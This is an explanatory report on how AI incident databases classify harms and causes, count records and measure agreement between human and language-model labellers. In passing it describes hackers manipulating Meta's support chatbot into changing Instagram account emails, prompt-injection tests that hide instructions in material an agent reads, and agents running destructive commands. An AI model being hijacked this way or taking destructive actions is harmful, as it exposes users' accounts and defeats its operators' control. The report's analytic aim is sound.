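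A category that sounds reasonable can have the same problem. When Allmendinger and colleagues checked their matches, the clear mismatches came from subdomains that covered very different harms. For example, "Lack of capability or robustness" includes both crashes of Tesla's cars and poor performance by the robots in its factories. Tesla warned about the cars in its filing, so the risk of poorly performing factory robots also counted as disclosed.

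An "other" category is still useful if somebody reads the records in it regularly. New kinds of harm are likely to appear there first, since no one has yet made a category for them. A tracker's editors could review these records every few months and create a new category once, say, ten of them describe the same kind of event. They would then need to relabel the older records, or the harm would seem to have begun when they created the category.

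### How many records a category needs

Finer categories leave fewer records in each. The AIID gains about 300 incidents a year, an average of 12 or 13 for each of the 24 MIT subdomains, but the distribution is very uneven. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounts for 193 of the 988 labelled incidents. If the same proportions hold for new incidents, this subdomain gets about 60 a year and the other 23 get an average of 10 or 11. The eight subdomains for human-computer interaction and for socioeconomic and environmental harm get one or two each.

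Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the yearly count typically varies from its average by about the square root of that average, so a category that averages 10 incidents a year would often have between 7 and 13. The table gives the smallest count in the following year that would be hard to attribute to chance, meaning that two years with the same underlying rate would differ by at least this much less than 5% of the time.

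| Category in the AIID | First year | Count needed in second year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small subdomain | 2 | 10 | 400% |
| A typical subdomain | 10 | 23 | 130% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 60 | 85 | 42% |
| All incidents | 300 | About 350 | 17% |

The number of records in a typical subdomain would therefore have to more than double in a year for the increase to be clearly more than chance. Decreases are just as hard to detect. If a new law reduced a type of harm by 70% and the number of records fell from ten to three, chance could still explain the difference. A government that judged the law by one year of AIID records might wrongly conclude that it had no clear effect.

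The increases needed would be larger than these figures, because incidents in a database are not independent. One AIID editor's search of the Kosovan press produced at least 15 records in three months, more than a typical subdomain gets in a year. A single scandal can also lead journalists to look for similar cases. Such bursts make the counts vary more than assumed in the table.

Testing many categories at once also produces false alarms. Someone who tests all 24 subdomains at the 5% level should expect about one a year, and it will stand out on a chart because it is the most dramatic change. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of categories. A subdomain with ten records one year would then need about 31 the next for the increase to be statistically significant.

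Small numbers also limit what the disclosure study can show. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed none of 65 incidents that damaged the information ecosystem, but the true rate of disclosure for such incidents could be as high as about 5%. They also conclude that disclosure of social harms has not improved. Companies disclosed one of 99 such incidents before 2024 (1%) and three of 70 afterwards (4%). The data rule out a large improvement, but a small one could easily have occurred.

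A larger database makes yearly changes easier to detect, though less than its size suggests. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled 9,001 incidents from three trackers, an average of about 35 per subdomain per year. At that level, an increase would need to be roughly 57% to stand out from chance. The real threshold is probably higher because the pool also depends on news coverage, which comes in bursts. For most subdomains it would be safer to combine several years, or to use the seven domains for yearly trends and the subdomains for finding and reading individual cases.

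The limits are even tighter for comparing products, as drug-safety analysts do with the PRR. The ratio is attractive for AI because it does not require the number of users, which companies seldom publish. But 20 companies and 24 subdomains make 480 combinations, more than the number of incidents the AIID adds in a year. Most combinations would have no records, and few would reach the minimum of three records.

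## How causes are recorded

A single "cause" field can mix three questions: whether the AI contributed to the harm, how the harm came about, and who was responsible. Each has a different answer in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510*. In spring 2026 hackers reportedly took over Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's, by persuading Meta's AI support chatbot to change the accounts' email addresses. The chatbot contributed, because the hackers got in through it. The harm came about because the chatbot could change account details without reliably checking who was asking. The hackers, Meta or both could be responsible. A labeller with only one field would have to choose between "hackers", "chatbot error" and "weak security", so a chart of that field would partly reflect which question each labeller had in mind.

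The AIID's but-for test deals with contribution before a record exists. The fields below are mostly about mechanism and responsibility.

### Goals, methods and failures

The AIID's main scheme for recording mechanisms is the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for news reports that give little technical detail (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). A labeller records the system's purpose (such as translation), the technology behind it (such as a transformer), and the technical failures that led to the harm. The labeller marks each label "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does, attaches the passage that supports it, and can add an explanation.

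Pittaras and McGregor use Incident 72 as an example. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The news reports make the system's purpose clear. To work out the technology, the labeller looks up earlier AIID incidents that involved translation and combines their labels with expert knowledge of how such software works. The labeller then adds the likely technology to the search, repeats it, and chooses the likely failures.

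This makes good use of limited evidence, but early labels can reinforce themselves. If the first three translation incidents are labelled "distributional bias" (roughly, training data that represent some groups or situations badly), later labellers will see that label every time they search and may choose it again. A chart could then show the same cause in 20 incidents when only three had evidence for it. Analysts could check for this by counting only labels backed by a passage about the same incident.

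In the first 41 incidents, "potential" labels made up 51% of the total, so whether a chart includes them matters a lot. In the AI Incident Database's current data, the most common known failure is generalization failure, meaning poor performance in situations unlike the training data, with 68 incidents. Distributional bias is fourth with 39, behind unsafe exposure or access (47) and lack of transparency (42). Including potential labels adds 25 incidents to distributional bias and moves it up to second place. The two categories it overtakes are not in the database's list of the most common potential labels, so each can have at most 15. A policymaker could therefore see bias as either the second or the fourth most common technical failure, depending on whether the chart includes potential labels.

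The mix of systems also affects these counts. Autonomous driving is the most common known purpose, with 37 incidents, compared with 18 for chatbots. Generalization failure might be less prominent if labellers had covered more of the recent chatbot cases.

Better journalism would fill only some of the gaps. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders from facts that nobody can recover. A company may not have logged what its system did, or a customer may have changed the system's settings. An incident that lasts for years may also involve several versions of a model, each with different faults, so one set of failure labels could combine faults that were never all present in any single version.

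### The same fraud in two schemes

The MIT causal taxonomy has three fields. "Entity" records whether the main cause was a human, an AI system or something else. "Intent" records whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether it arose before or after deployment. The table applies both schemes to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 200*, the 2019 voice-clone fraud against a British firm. The MIT labels come from the database, and the GMF labels are an interpretation of the GMF definitions.

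| Field | Label |
|---|---|
| GMF goal | Voice generation |
| GMF method | A neural network that generates speech ("potential") |
| GMF failure | None |
| MIT entity | Human |
| MIT intent | Intentional |
| MIT timing | Post-deployment |

Both codings are reasonable, since the software worked as intended and a person chose to commit the crime. But each new fraud of this kind raises the human and intentional shares in the MIT data while adding nothing to a chart of GMF failures.

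In the invented example below, AI systems fail exactly as often in both years, and only the number of deepfake frauds changes.

| Type of incident | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| System failures labelled "AI" | 70 | 70 |
| System failures labelled "human" | 10 | 10 |
| Deepfake frauds, all labelled "human" | 20 | 80 |
| Share labelled "human" | 30% | 56% |

The human share nearly doubles. The share of incidents that are system failures falls from 80% to 50%, which could look like an improvement in reliability, although there are still 80 system failures.

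### Are people causing more of the harm?

The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker shows a similar trend. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents with an intentional cause and the share attributed to humans both rose every year. Over the same period, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation became a larger share of incidents, while lack of capability or robustness became a smaller one. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

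The simplest explanation is that the mix of incidents changed. An AI Incident Database page with older counts lists 157 incidents of malicious use, compared with 283 in the newer data. That increase of 126 makes up most of the net growth of 159 across the five largest domains. The two sets of counts are not fully comparable, because the number of system failures fell from 270 to 261, so some records must have been relabelled or removed.

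To test this explanation, an analyst could calculate the human share separately for each domain and year. The tracker's website already has a chart of this kind for discrimination and toxicity. If the human share stayed level within every domain, the overall rise would come entirely from the changing mix of domains. If it also rose among, say, privacy incidents, there would be another cause as well, such as a change in how people use the systems or in how the language model labels incidents.

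The trend still has some practical value. A rising share of intentional incidents is some evidence that more criminals are using AI, and if they are, banks and police need to respond. But the trend doesn't show that AI systems have become more reliable, and it is weak evidence about whether developers deserve less of the blame. A developer could have made a voice-cloning tool much harder to misuse, yet the MIT label for the fraud would be the same.

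The "human" label is also broader than it sounds. According to the AI Incident Database, it covers choosing poor training data as well as malicious design and misuse, while "AI" covers the system's own decisions and actions. Amazon's recruiting tool, which ranked women lower, fits both labels because engineers chose the training data and the software did the ranking. If the case were labelled "human", a chart of causes would group the engineers' choice of data with voice-clone fraud.

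The label "intentional" can also mislead. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, 416 are intentional, but only 281 have a human as the main cause and eight have "other". Even if all of those were intentional, at least 127 intentional incidents would have AI as the main cause. This is possible because the label covers the expected results of pursuing a goal, not malice. A police force that deliberately uses facial recognition to track protesters might be an example, if the labeller treats the software as the cause. Reading "intentional" as "caused by malicious people" is therefore wrong for at least 30% of the intentional incidents.

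The timing field hardly varies, since 958 of the 988 incidents (97%) are post-deployment. This follows largely from what the AIID collects, because most harm to the public happens when people use a system. The faults themselves may have arisen earlier, as when a model acquires a bias during training and harms people years later.

### Developers, deployers and hackers

The AIID has separate fields for the developers and deployers involved in an incident. Atherton and McGregor define the developer as whoever built, trained or supplied the system, and the deployer as whoever selected, operated or authorised it, or intentionally used it in the real world. Intentional users can include attackers, so the record of the Instagram takeovers lists Meta, Instagram and hackers as deployers.

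Allmendinger and colleagues include the same incident but code Meta alone as both provider and deployer. They use the EU AI Act's definitions, which are meant to identify organisations with legal duties. Under them, a hacker who tricks a company's chatbot is not its deployer. AIM's account is closer to this view. The automated explanation in OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) attributes the incident to a malfunction in the chatbot's security logic.

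The choice affects any ranking of companies. When several organisations deploy a system, Allmendinger and colleagues divide the incident equally among them. If they had used the AIID's list, they would have assigned a third of this incident to the hackers and two-thirds to Meta and its subsidiary Instagram. Under their own labels, they assign all of it to Meta. One incident has little effect on a ranking, but if attacks on AI agents become common, using the AIID's fields could make companies with weak security look considerably better.

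According to the AIID's guide, a listed party is not necessarily solely responsible, and listing the hackers helps researchers find attacks. A separate field for attackers would do this equally well without suggesting that the hackers and Meta had the same role. The guide already distinguishes misuse, failure and security as ways of analysing an incident, and gives a manipulated support chatbot as an example of security.

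Missing names create another bias. Editors are rightly not allowed to guess which company made a tool, so rankings of developers include only incidents where somebody identified the product. In the 2019 voice-clone fraud, the developer is unknown and the deployers are "scammers". If such frauds make up a growing share of incidents, a smaller share will be attributed to any company. Social networks that carry deepfake scams are also usually listed as systems involved rather than as deployers, unless they ran the AI themselves, so a chart of deployers would include the scammers but omit the platform that sold them advertising.

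Roles also affect the findings about company filings. Allmendinger and colleagues report that companies had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Different role labels could change these percentages. They also tried counting companies that had supplied a component, such as the language model inside another firm's product. This added 53 incidents, but the share of incidents that companies never disclosed stayed at about half. Other studies that compare companies should run a similar check.

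### When organisations can be the cause

The choice between "AI" and "human" has no obvious category for a company that cut corners. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) added one. Two researchers started with the 622 reports in AIAAIC's repository from 2023 and 2024, selected those labelled as privacy or ethical issues, and added new incidents as they appeared. Screening left 202 incidents. Each week the researchers coded the reports independently and met to resolve disagreements. They could assign several causes to one incident.

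| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% |
| Human | 69 | 34% |
| AI technical | 25 | 12% |
| Developer | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% |

The most common organisational cause was a lack of informed consent or transparency, such as when social media companies trained models on users' data without properly asking. Human causes included misuse and excessive trust in AI. The study also gives developer companies the largest share of responsibility, although its table has only ten incidents with a developer cause. These findings are compatible because a developer's failure to ask for consent counts as an organisational cause, while the developer category covers only systems built with harmful functions.

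The 58% can't be generalised to all AI incidents, because a sample of privacy and ethical issues is bound to contain many failures of consent and few car crashes. The selection also depended on AIAAIC's labels, which were incomplete. When the researchers read 20 reports without those labels, 12 fitted their definitions anyway. At that rate, nearly 250 of the 412 reports they left out would have qualified, more than the study analysed. The researchers thought the 12 showed similar patterns, but 12 is a small number from which to judge percentages.

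Some of the causes also explain a controversy rather than a harm. One human cause is the public's lack of trust in AI, as when more than 56,000 parents in South Korea opposed AI textbooks. Their distrust may explain why the government delayed the textbooks, but it did not make the textbooks harmful. A safety team trying to reduce "human causes" would need to leave such cases out.

Having more categories lets the study describe a deepfake scam more fully. It can record the people who made the fake as a human cause and a platform's lack of rules against such material as an organisational one. The same scam would have only a human cause in the MIT data and no failure in GMF. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which analyses 499 incidents, attributes most of them to problems with how people use the systems, and finds that the harm usually affects people other than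 the user. The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because they cover different incidents and researchers may differ on whether to classify an event as misuse by a customer or a company's failure to prevent it.

### Required fields for agent failures

Kumar and colleagues went further in their 2026 registry of agent incidents by making several mechanism fields compulsory. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing databases, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. For each record they coded how much the agent could do alone, which part of the system was involved, how the incident started and whether any safeguard worked. One person made or settled the labels and another checked them all.

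They also recorded the AI's causal role, which separates cases that other trackers often combine.

| Causal role | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Researchers only elicited a response | 2 | 0 |

People probably hear about bad advice mainly after someone has acted on it and been harmed, whereas security researchers publish many agent flaws that have never harmed anyone. The 86% therefore doesn't mean that following an AI's advice is more dangerous than letting an agent act.

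The same problem affects the registry's most striking pattern. Among records in which a generative system acted, harm had occurred in 8% of cases with simple assistants and 54% of cases with fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from security disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records of fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the share of cases with harm ranged only from 34% to 45%, with assistants at 42%. They warn that some groups are too small for a precise adjustment. Autonomy may still increase the danger, but the registry can't be used to show that it does.

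Even when a field is compulsory, the evidence needed to fill it may not exist. In 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources did not show whether safeguards worked, and the field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. The causal role was debatable in 113 records, and the share of agent-acted cases with realised harm could range from 27% to 42% depending on how Kumar and colleagues assigned them. Recording "unknown" is still better than leaving a field blank, because it shows that somebody looked for the evidence. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

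The registry is more useful as a list of possible mechanisms than as a measure of how common each one is. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 safety tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands, and 87 of them did real harm. A company that used only InjecAgent would never test for such failures. This holds even if the registry is unrepresentative, because one real case is enough to show that a failure can happen.

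### How medicine grades causes

Drug-safety assessors often grade how likely a drug is to have caused an event, separately from how it might have done so. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre use six categories, known as the WHO-UMC system.

| Category | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other explanation; the patient improves when the drug stops; the event is distinctive, or returns when the patient takes the drug again |
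| Probable | Reasonable timing; another explanation is unlikely; the patient improves when the drug stops |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | More data are needed, or are already under review |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

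The Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, uses ten questions instead of overall judgement to assess whether a drug caused an adverse event. For instance, an assessor adds two points if the event came after the drug and subtracts one if something else could have caused it. The total runs from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means a definite link, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

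Assessors disagree a great deal without such a scale. Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 cases. Pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of cases when they had only the definitions of the categories, and on 83% to 92% when they used the scale's questions. Arimone and colleagues (2005) had five experts judge 150 pairs of drugs and events without a scale, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance. However, García-Cortés and colleagues (2008) found that the Naranjo scale was neither valid nor reliable for liver injuries, which have many possible causes and need more specific questions. Assessors can also agree on a wrong answer if the questions bias them all towards it.

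AI trackers could adopt the grades more easily than they could gather the evidence needed to assign them. A doctor can often stop a drug and see whether the patient recovers. The closest equivalent for AI is to rerun the decision, which a welfare office could do if it still had the same software and the applicant's data. Nobody can rerun a chatbot's conversations with a user who has died. Most AI incidents known only from the press would probably be graded "possible" or "unassessable".

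Those grades would still be informative. GMF has markers for "almost certainly" and "probably", but a missing failure label could mean that nobody has examined the incident, that the reports were too vague, or that the system worked as designed. WHO-UMC's last two categories distinguish cases where more work might help from those where it would not.

### Reading the cause from the repair

Software engineers have a better source of evidence in the repair. In Orthogonal Defect Classification, which Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published in 1992, the programmer who fixes a defect records its type according to what the fix changed. An "assignment" defect might need a new starting value for a variable, and a "checking" defect might need an added test of the user's input. A "function" defect is larger and requires a design change. "Orthogonal" means that the types should not overlap, so each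 defect has only one type.

Engineers separately record the trigger, meaning the condition that exposed the defect. A program might contain a defect for years and fail only when thousands of people log in at once, in which case the heavy load is the trigger.

The method becomes useful when a team compares defect types across the phases of a project. Function defects should mostly appear during design and early testing, then decline. If they are still common in the final tests, the design reviews probably missed them, and fixing each defect will not correct the weakness in the reviews. Triggers help the team find gaps in its testing. If customers keep finding defects when they restart the program after a crash, the testers probably did too little restart testing.

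This works because the engineers have seen the repair, recorded nearly all the defects they found, and know which phase each one came from. A journalist usually knows none of this. Meta said it had resolved the Instagram problem, but it could have done so by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, adding an identity check or removing the chatbot's ability to change email addresses. Each repair would suggest a different type of defect. An outsider who labels the cause from a news story is guessing at the repair, and the distribution of such guesses cannot show which stage of Meta's development went wrong.

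Even when a repair is known, it may reveal less about the cause of a failure in an AI system than in ordinary software. A company might stop the harm by adding a filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers, without learning why the model gave them. Developers would need to report whether they had removed a fault or only contained it.

Triggers are more promising for AI trackers because outsiders can often see them. The hackers' requests triggered the account takeovers, and an unusual road layout might trigger a crash. Kumar and colleagues' field for how an incident started already records something similar. A tracker could record triggers for most incidents and add the type of defect only when a company, court or investigator has described the repair.

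### Is there ever one root cause?

Many safety researchers object to naming a single cause. In his 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argued that serious accidents require several small failures, none of which is sufficient alone. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that investigators can nearly always ask what led to a supposed root cause, so where they stop is partly arbitrary. They often stop at the last person who could have prevented the accident. Leveson recommends examining why the whole system, including managers and regulators, failed to control the danger.

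The 2018 Uber crash supports this view. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also arranged for the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

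A labeller could reasonably classify this crash as a technical failure, a human error or an organisational failure. If the label is "human error", a company might dismiss the driver, but the next driver would face the same long, monotonous task. If it is "technical failure", the company might improve the software and still leave one tired person as the only backup. A chart of thousands of such labels would largely show how far investigators had traced the causes of each incident.

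However, nobody can read 1,600 detailed investigations before deciding what to fix, and most AI incidents have no investigation to read. Regulators who want to know whether disabled safety features contribute to many crashes need a field they can count. Simplified labels can be useful if everyone simplifies in the same way. Even a crude field might show that distracted safety drivers appear in dozens of crashes, which no single investigation could show.

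Trackers can meet most of the objection by recording several contributing factors instead of one root cause. For the Uber crash, they would mark "yes" for the software, the disabled braking, the driver and the company's procedures. This is better than a single cause field, and an analyst could still report the percentage of incidents that involved each factor.

This approach has a drawback, however, because thorough investigations find more factors. The Uber crash has a detailed federal report, while the only evidence for many other incidents is one newspaper article. If labellers marked "no" for every factor an article didn't mention, organisational failures would seem rare wherever nobody had investigated the organisation. Labellers therefore need a third option, "unknown", for each factor.

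## How consistently labels are applied

Two careful people can read the same article about an AI incident and label it differently. If this happens often, a chart of the labels partly reflects who did the labelling. To measure how often it happens, researchers ask two or more people, or a person and a language model, to label the same records independently, and then compare the labels. The extent to which the labels match is called inter-rater agreement.

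### Cohen's kappa

If two people read the same 100 incidents and decide whether each one involved discrimination, they will sometimes agree by chance. The percentage of incidents on which they agree can therefore overstate how consistently they apply the label.

| | Second person: yes | Second person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: yes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| First person: no | 5 | 70 | 75 |
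| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 incidents. But if the first person had said yes to 25% of incidents at random and the second to 20%, both would have said yes to about 5% (0.25 × 0.20) and no to about 60% (0.75 × 0.80). They would have agreed on 65% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 35% they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

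A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Researchers often describe 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect, but these boundaries are only conventions.

Kappa tends to be lower for rare categories. Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 incidents belongs to a category. One says yes to ten and the other to nine, but they both say yes to only two. They would still agree on 85 incidents, but chance agreement would be about 83% and kappa only 0.13. Comparing the kappas of a common category and a rare one is therefore risky.

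Studies of AI incidents also use two related measures. Quadratic weighted kappa suits ordered scales such as severity because it penalises larger disagreements more, with a gap of three levels counting nine times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale to kappa but can handle missing labels and more than two labellers. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

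### How well people and language models agree

Four studies from 2026 measured agreement on AI incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight language models labelled ten incidents. Mengesha and colleagues used a model to search the AIID, and compared it with three people on self-driving car crashes and with four people on chatbots and self-harm. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, labelled 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from AIM. They measured agreement between two people on a random 150 of these before the two discussed their differences. Allmendinger and colleagues labelled their 9,001 incidents with a language model, and compared its labels with one person's on 100 incidents and with a smaller model's on a tenth of the full set.

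| Study | Who labelled | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Two people | Severity of harm | 0.31 (weighted kappa) |
| MIT | Two people | Risk level under the EU AI Act | 0.56 (weighted kappa) |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Pairs of people | Whether a record matches the question | 0.56 for cars, 0.68 for chatbots |
| Mengesha and colleagues | A model and a person | Whether a record matches the question | 0.69 for cars, 0.81 for chatbots |
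| Jiao and colleagues | Two people | Category of harm | 0.73 (alpha) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two people | Type of failure | 0.67 (alpha) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two people | Whether a worse outcome was plausible | 0.58 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | A model and a person | All labels together | 0.92 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two models | Type of risk | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two models | Who was harmed | 0.76 to 0.83 |
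| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two models | Where the harm arose | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two models | Deployer | 0.66 to 0.84 |

The lowest agreement figure is for severity. MIT's experts had the same instructions and used only the reports in the AIID, but their ratings agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Each expert rated ten types of harm in each of ten incidents. Most incidents cause only a few types of harm, so the experts may have agreed on most of the ratings and disagreed mainly about the harms that occurred. A chart of severe incidents depends on those ratings. In 2025 Mylius reported a similar problem with the tracker's automatic labels. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a person's, and a few were much further off. Differences were more common for harms that are hard to quantify.

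Several models in the MIT pilot matched or exceeded the agreement between the experts on severity, domain and cause. The models did much worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight had negative scores. MIT then used one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to review all the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every taxonomy. But MIT tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents used to develop them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT plans to keep a separate set of incidents for future checks. The sample was also so small that, for labels with one rating per incident, changing a single incident moves the percentage of matches by ten points.

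The pilot's method also favours the models. MIT compared the experts' labels with each other before the experts discussed them, but compared the models' labels with those the experts agreed on afterwards. If two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 68% of the time. Both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. If their discussion always leads to the right answer, a model that is right 70% of the time will match that answer 70% of the time. It will therefore appear to do better than the experts, even though it makes more mistakes than either of them.

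Mengesha and colleagues made a fairer comparison because they measured every pair of labellers the same way. Their model agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other, but they had only three to six pairs of people per topic and ran the model only once. One person agreed perfectly with the model about chatbots, possibly because that person had seen the model's answers. If the average agreement of 0.81 covers all four pairs, it drops to about 0.75 without that pair.

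Their overall figures also hide the model's weaker agreement with people on one criterion. To match the question about cars, a record had to involve a self-driving vehicle and an injury or property damage. The model agreed well with people about the vehicle (0.77) but only moderately about the injury or damage (0.51), where people agreed with each other much more (0.80). The overall figure was 0.69, higher than for injury or damage, partly because a record that fails either test doesn't match, so two labellers can reject it for different reasons and still agree.

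Allmendinger and colleagues report 0.92, the highest figure in the table. Their instructions probably helped by requiring the model to support each label with an exact quotation from the sources, or write "unknown" if it found none. However, the figure combines easy labels with hard ones and relies on one person. The two models they compared both come from Anthropic, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Even so, agreement on the deployer varied from 0.66 to 0.84 across three runs with the same instructions. Allmendinger and colleagues resolved the disagreements by hand, but a tracker that skipped this step could assign incidents to different companies each time it ran the software.

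The MIT pilot also tested how often each model gave the same labels across three runs. Opus 4.6 had the highest average, at 94%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 69%. If a tracker reran a model like Haiku on its records, many labels could change even if nobody had edited them.

These results suggest that good language models can label most fields about as consistently as people can. This is a good reason to use them on thousands of records, but human consistency is a low standard for severity labels.

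### Are causes harder to label than harms?

Jiao and colleagues found slightly lower agreement on types of failure (0.67) than on harms (0.73). With 150 incidents, each figure is probably uncertain by nearly 0.1 in either direction, so the gap could be due to chance. A real difference would be plausible, because an article about an incident usually describes the harm but often leaves the cause unclear.

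One of Jiao and colleagues' examples shows why causes are difficult to label consistently. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues recorded the failure as poor reliability because the software had made the mistake. They also note that no person had to confirm the alert before police responded, so another labeller might reasonably have chosen inadequate oversight. They had to choose a label for the harm too, and recorded it as a loss of autonomy instead of physical harm because the student had no bodily injury.

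The two labellers had the most trouble separating violations of contextual norms (using AI in a way that breaks the expectations of a particular setting) from failures to follow rules and regulations. They also found it hard to separate improper use from malicious use. The first difficulty affects one of the study's main results, that violations of contextual norms are the most common failure. There are 398 of these violations and 227 failures to follow rules, so moving 86 incidents from the first category to the second would reverse their order.

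The study's broader finding, that failures in how people and organisations deployed AI outnumber technical failures of the models, would hold despite considerable disagreement over labels. The first group, which includes both categories, has 779 failures, and the second has 196. Nearly 300 incidents would have to move from the first group to the second to make them equal. Jiao and colleagues still treat this finding, like all their findings about failures, as provisional.

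In the MIT pilot, the models scored higher on causes than on the other four taxonomies, which seems to contradict this. But MIT's causal fields have only three options each, and the pilot measured the percentage of exact matches without correcting for chance. One of the three fields is timing, and 97% of the labelled incidents in the AIID are "post-deployment", so always choosing that option would nearly always be right.

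The labels from the two models that Allmendinger and colleagues compared agreed less on where a harm arose (in the system's capabilities, in people's interaction with it, or in its wider effects on society) than on the type of risk. Where a harm arose is closer to a question about cause, which gives some support to the idea that causes are harder to label consistently. Detailed labels for causes are probably a little less reliable than labels for types of harm, but there is little evidence. Severity labels seem to be less reliable than either. The number of overlapping options may affect reliability more than whether a field describes a cause or a harm.

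Clear instructions reduce the variation between labellers but do not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues report this result after repeated revisions to the definitions, examples and procedures of the CSET harm taxonomy. They attribute the remaining variation partly to labellers' different cultural and personal experiences.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Labellers can agree and still be wrong. If the only article about an incident blames the wrong company, everyone who reads it carefully will give the same wrong label. Models trained on similar text may also misunderstand a category in the same way.

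*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* by Lambros and Wilson (2026) provides the best evidence of how large this problem can be. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks. To compare its experts' ranking with real incidents, Lambros and Wilson collected 6,639 records, most from software vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models from different developers sorted the records into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope.

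One reviewer then checked 1,200 incidents, labelling each from its text alone before looking at the models' votes and making a final decision. The final label differed from the models' consensus in 553 cases (46%). Some of these differences may be the reviewer's mistakes, because nobody checked the reviewer's decisions. Lambros and Wilson call this lack of checking the study's central limitation.

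The reviewer's first labels had differed from the consensus even more often, in about 75% of cases (roughly 900 incidents), so the reviewer adopted the models' answer after seeing it in at least about 350 cases. Some of those changes must have corrected mistakes, but in others the reviewer may have deferred to the models. Studies that use people to check a model should report the labels from before and after the person sees the model's answers, as this one does, so that readers can judge how much the model influenced the check.

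Accuracy varied widely between categories. Labels were correct 93% of the time for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that override its intended ones, but only 13% of the time for weaknesses in the databases of numerical representations that some AI systems search. A chart of the latter category would therefore mostly show mislabelled entries.

Some categories also overlap so much that no labeller could separate them reliably. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack that uses video to get past safety filters. If all three models label such videos as misinformation, their labels will match, but the count for misinformation will be high partly because they applied that label instead of others that also fit.

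Labelling errors do not always change the ranking of categories much. The classifier that supplied the counts for the ranking never marked anything as out of scope, although about 38% of the 1,200 checked incidents belonged there, so it overstated the size of several categories. But its ranking had a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking based on the reviewer's final labels, where 1 would mean an identical order. The reviewer had seen the models' votes, so this is not a fully independent test. It still suggests that the order of the categories is more reliable than the number of incidents in any one of them.

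Lambros and Wilson also corrected the counts for known errors. In its simplest form, the correction multiplies the number of labelled incidents by the share that are correct, then divides by the share of true cases that the classifier finds. If a category has 100 labelled incidents, 13 of them are correct and the classifier finds half of all true cases, the best estimate is 26 incidents. The error rates are uncertain, so Lambros and Wilson gave each category a range of possible ranks. Misinformation very likely ranked between first and fifth, while prompt injection could be anywhere from fourth to 18th.

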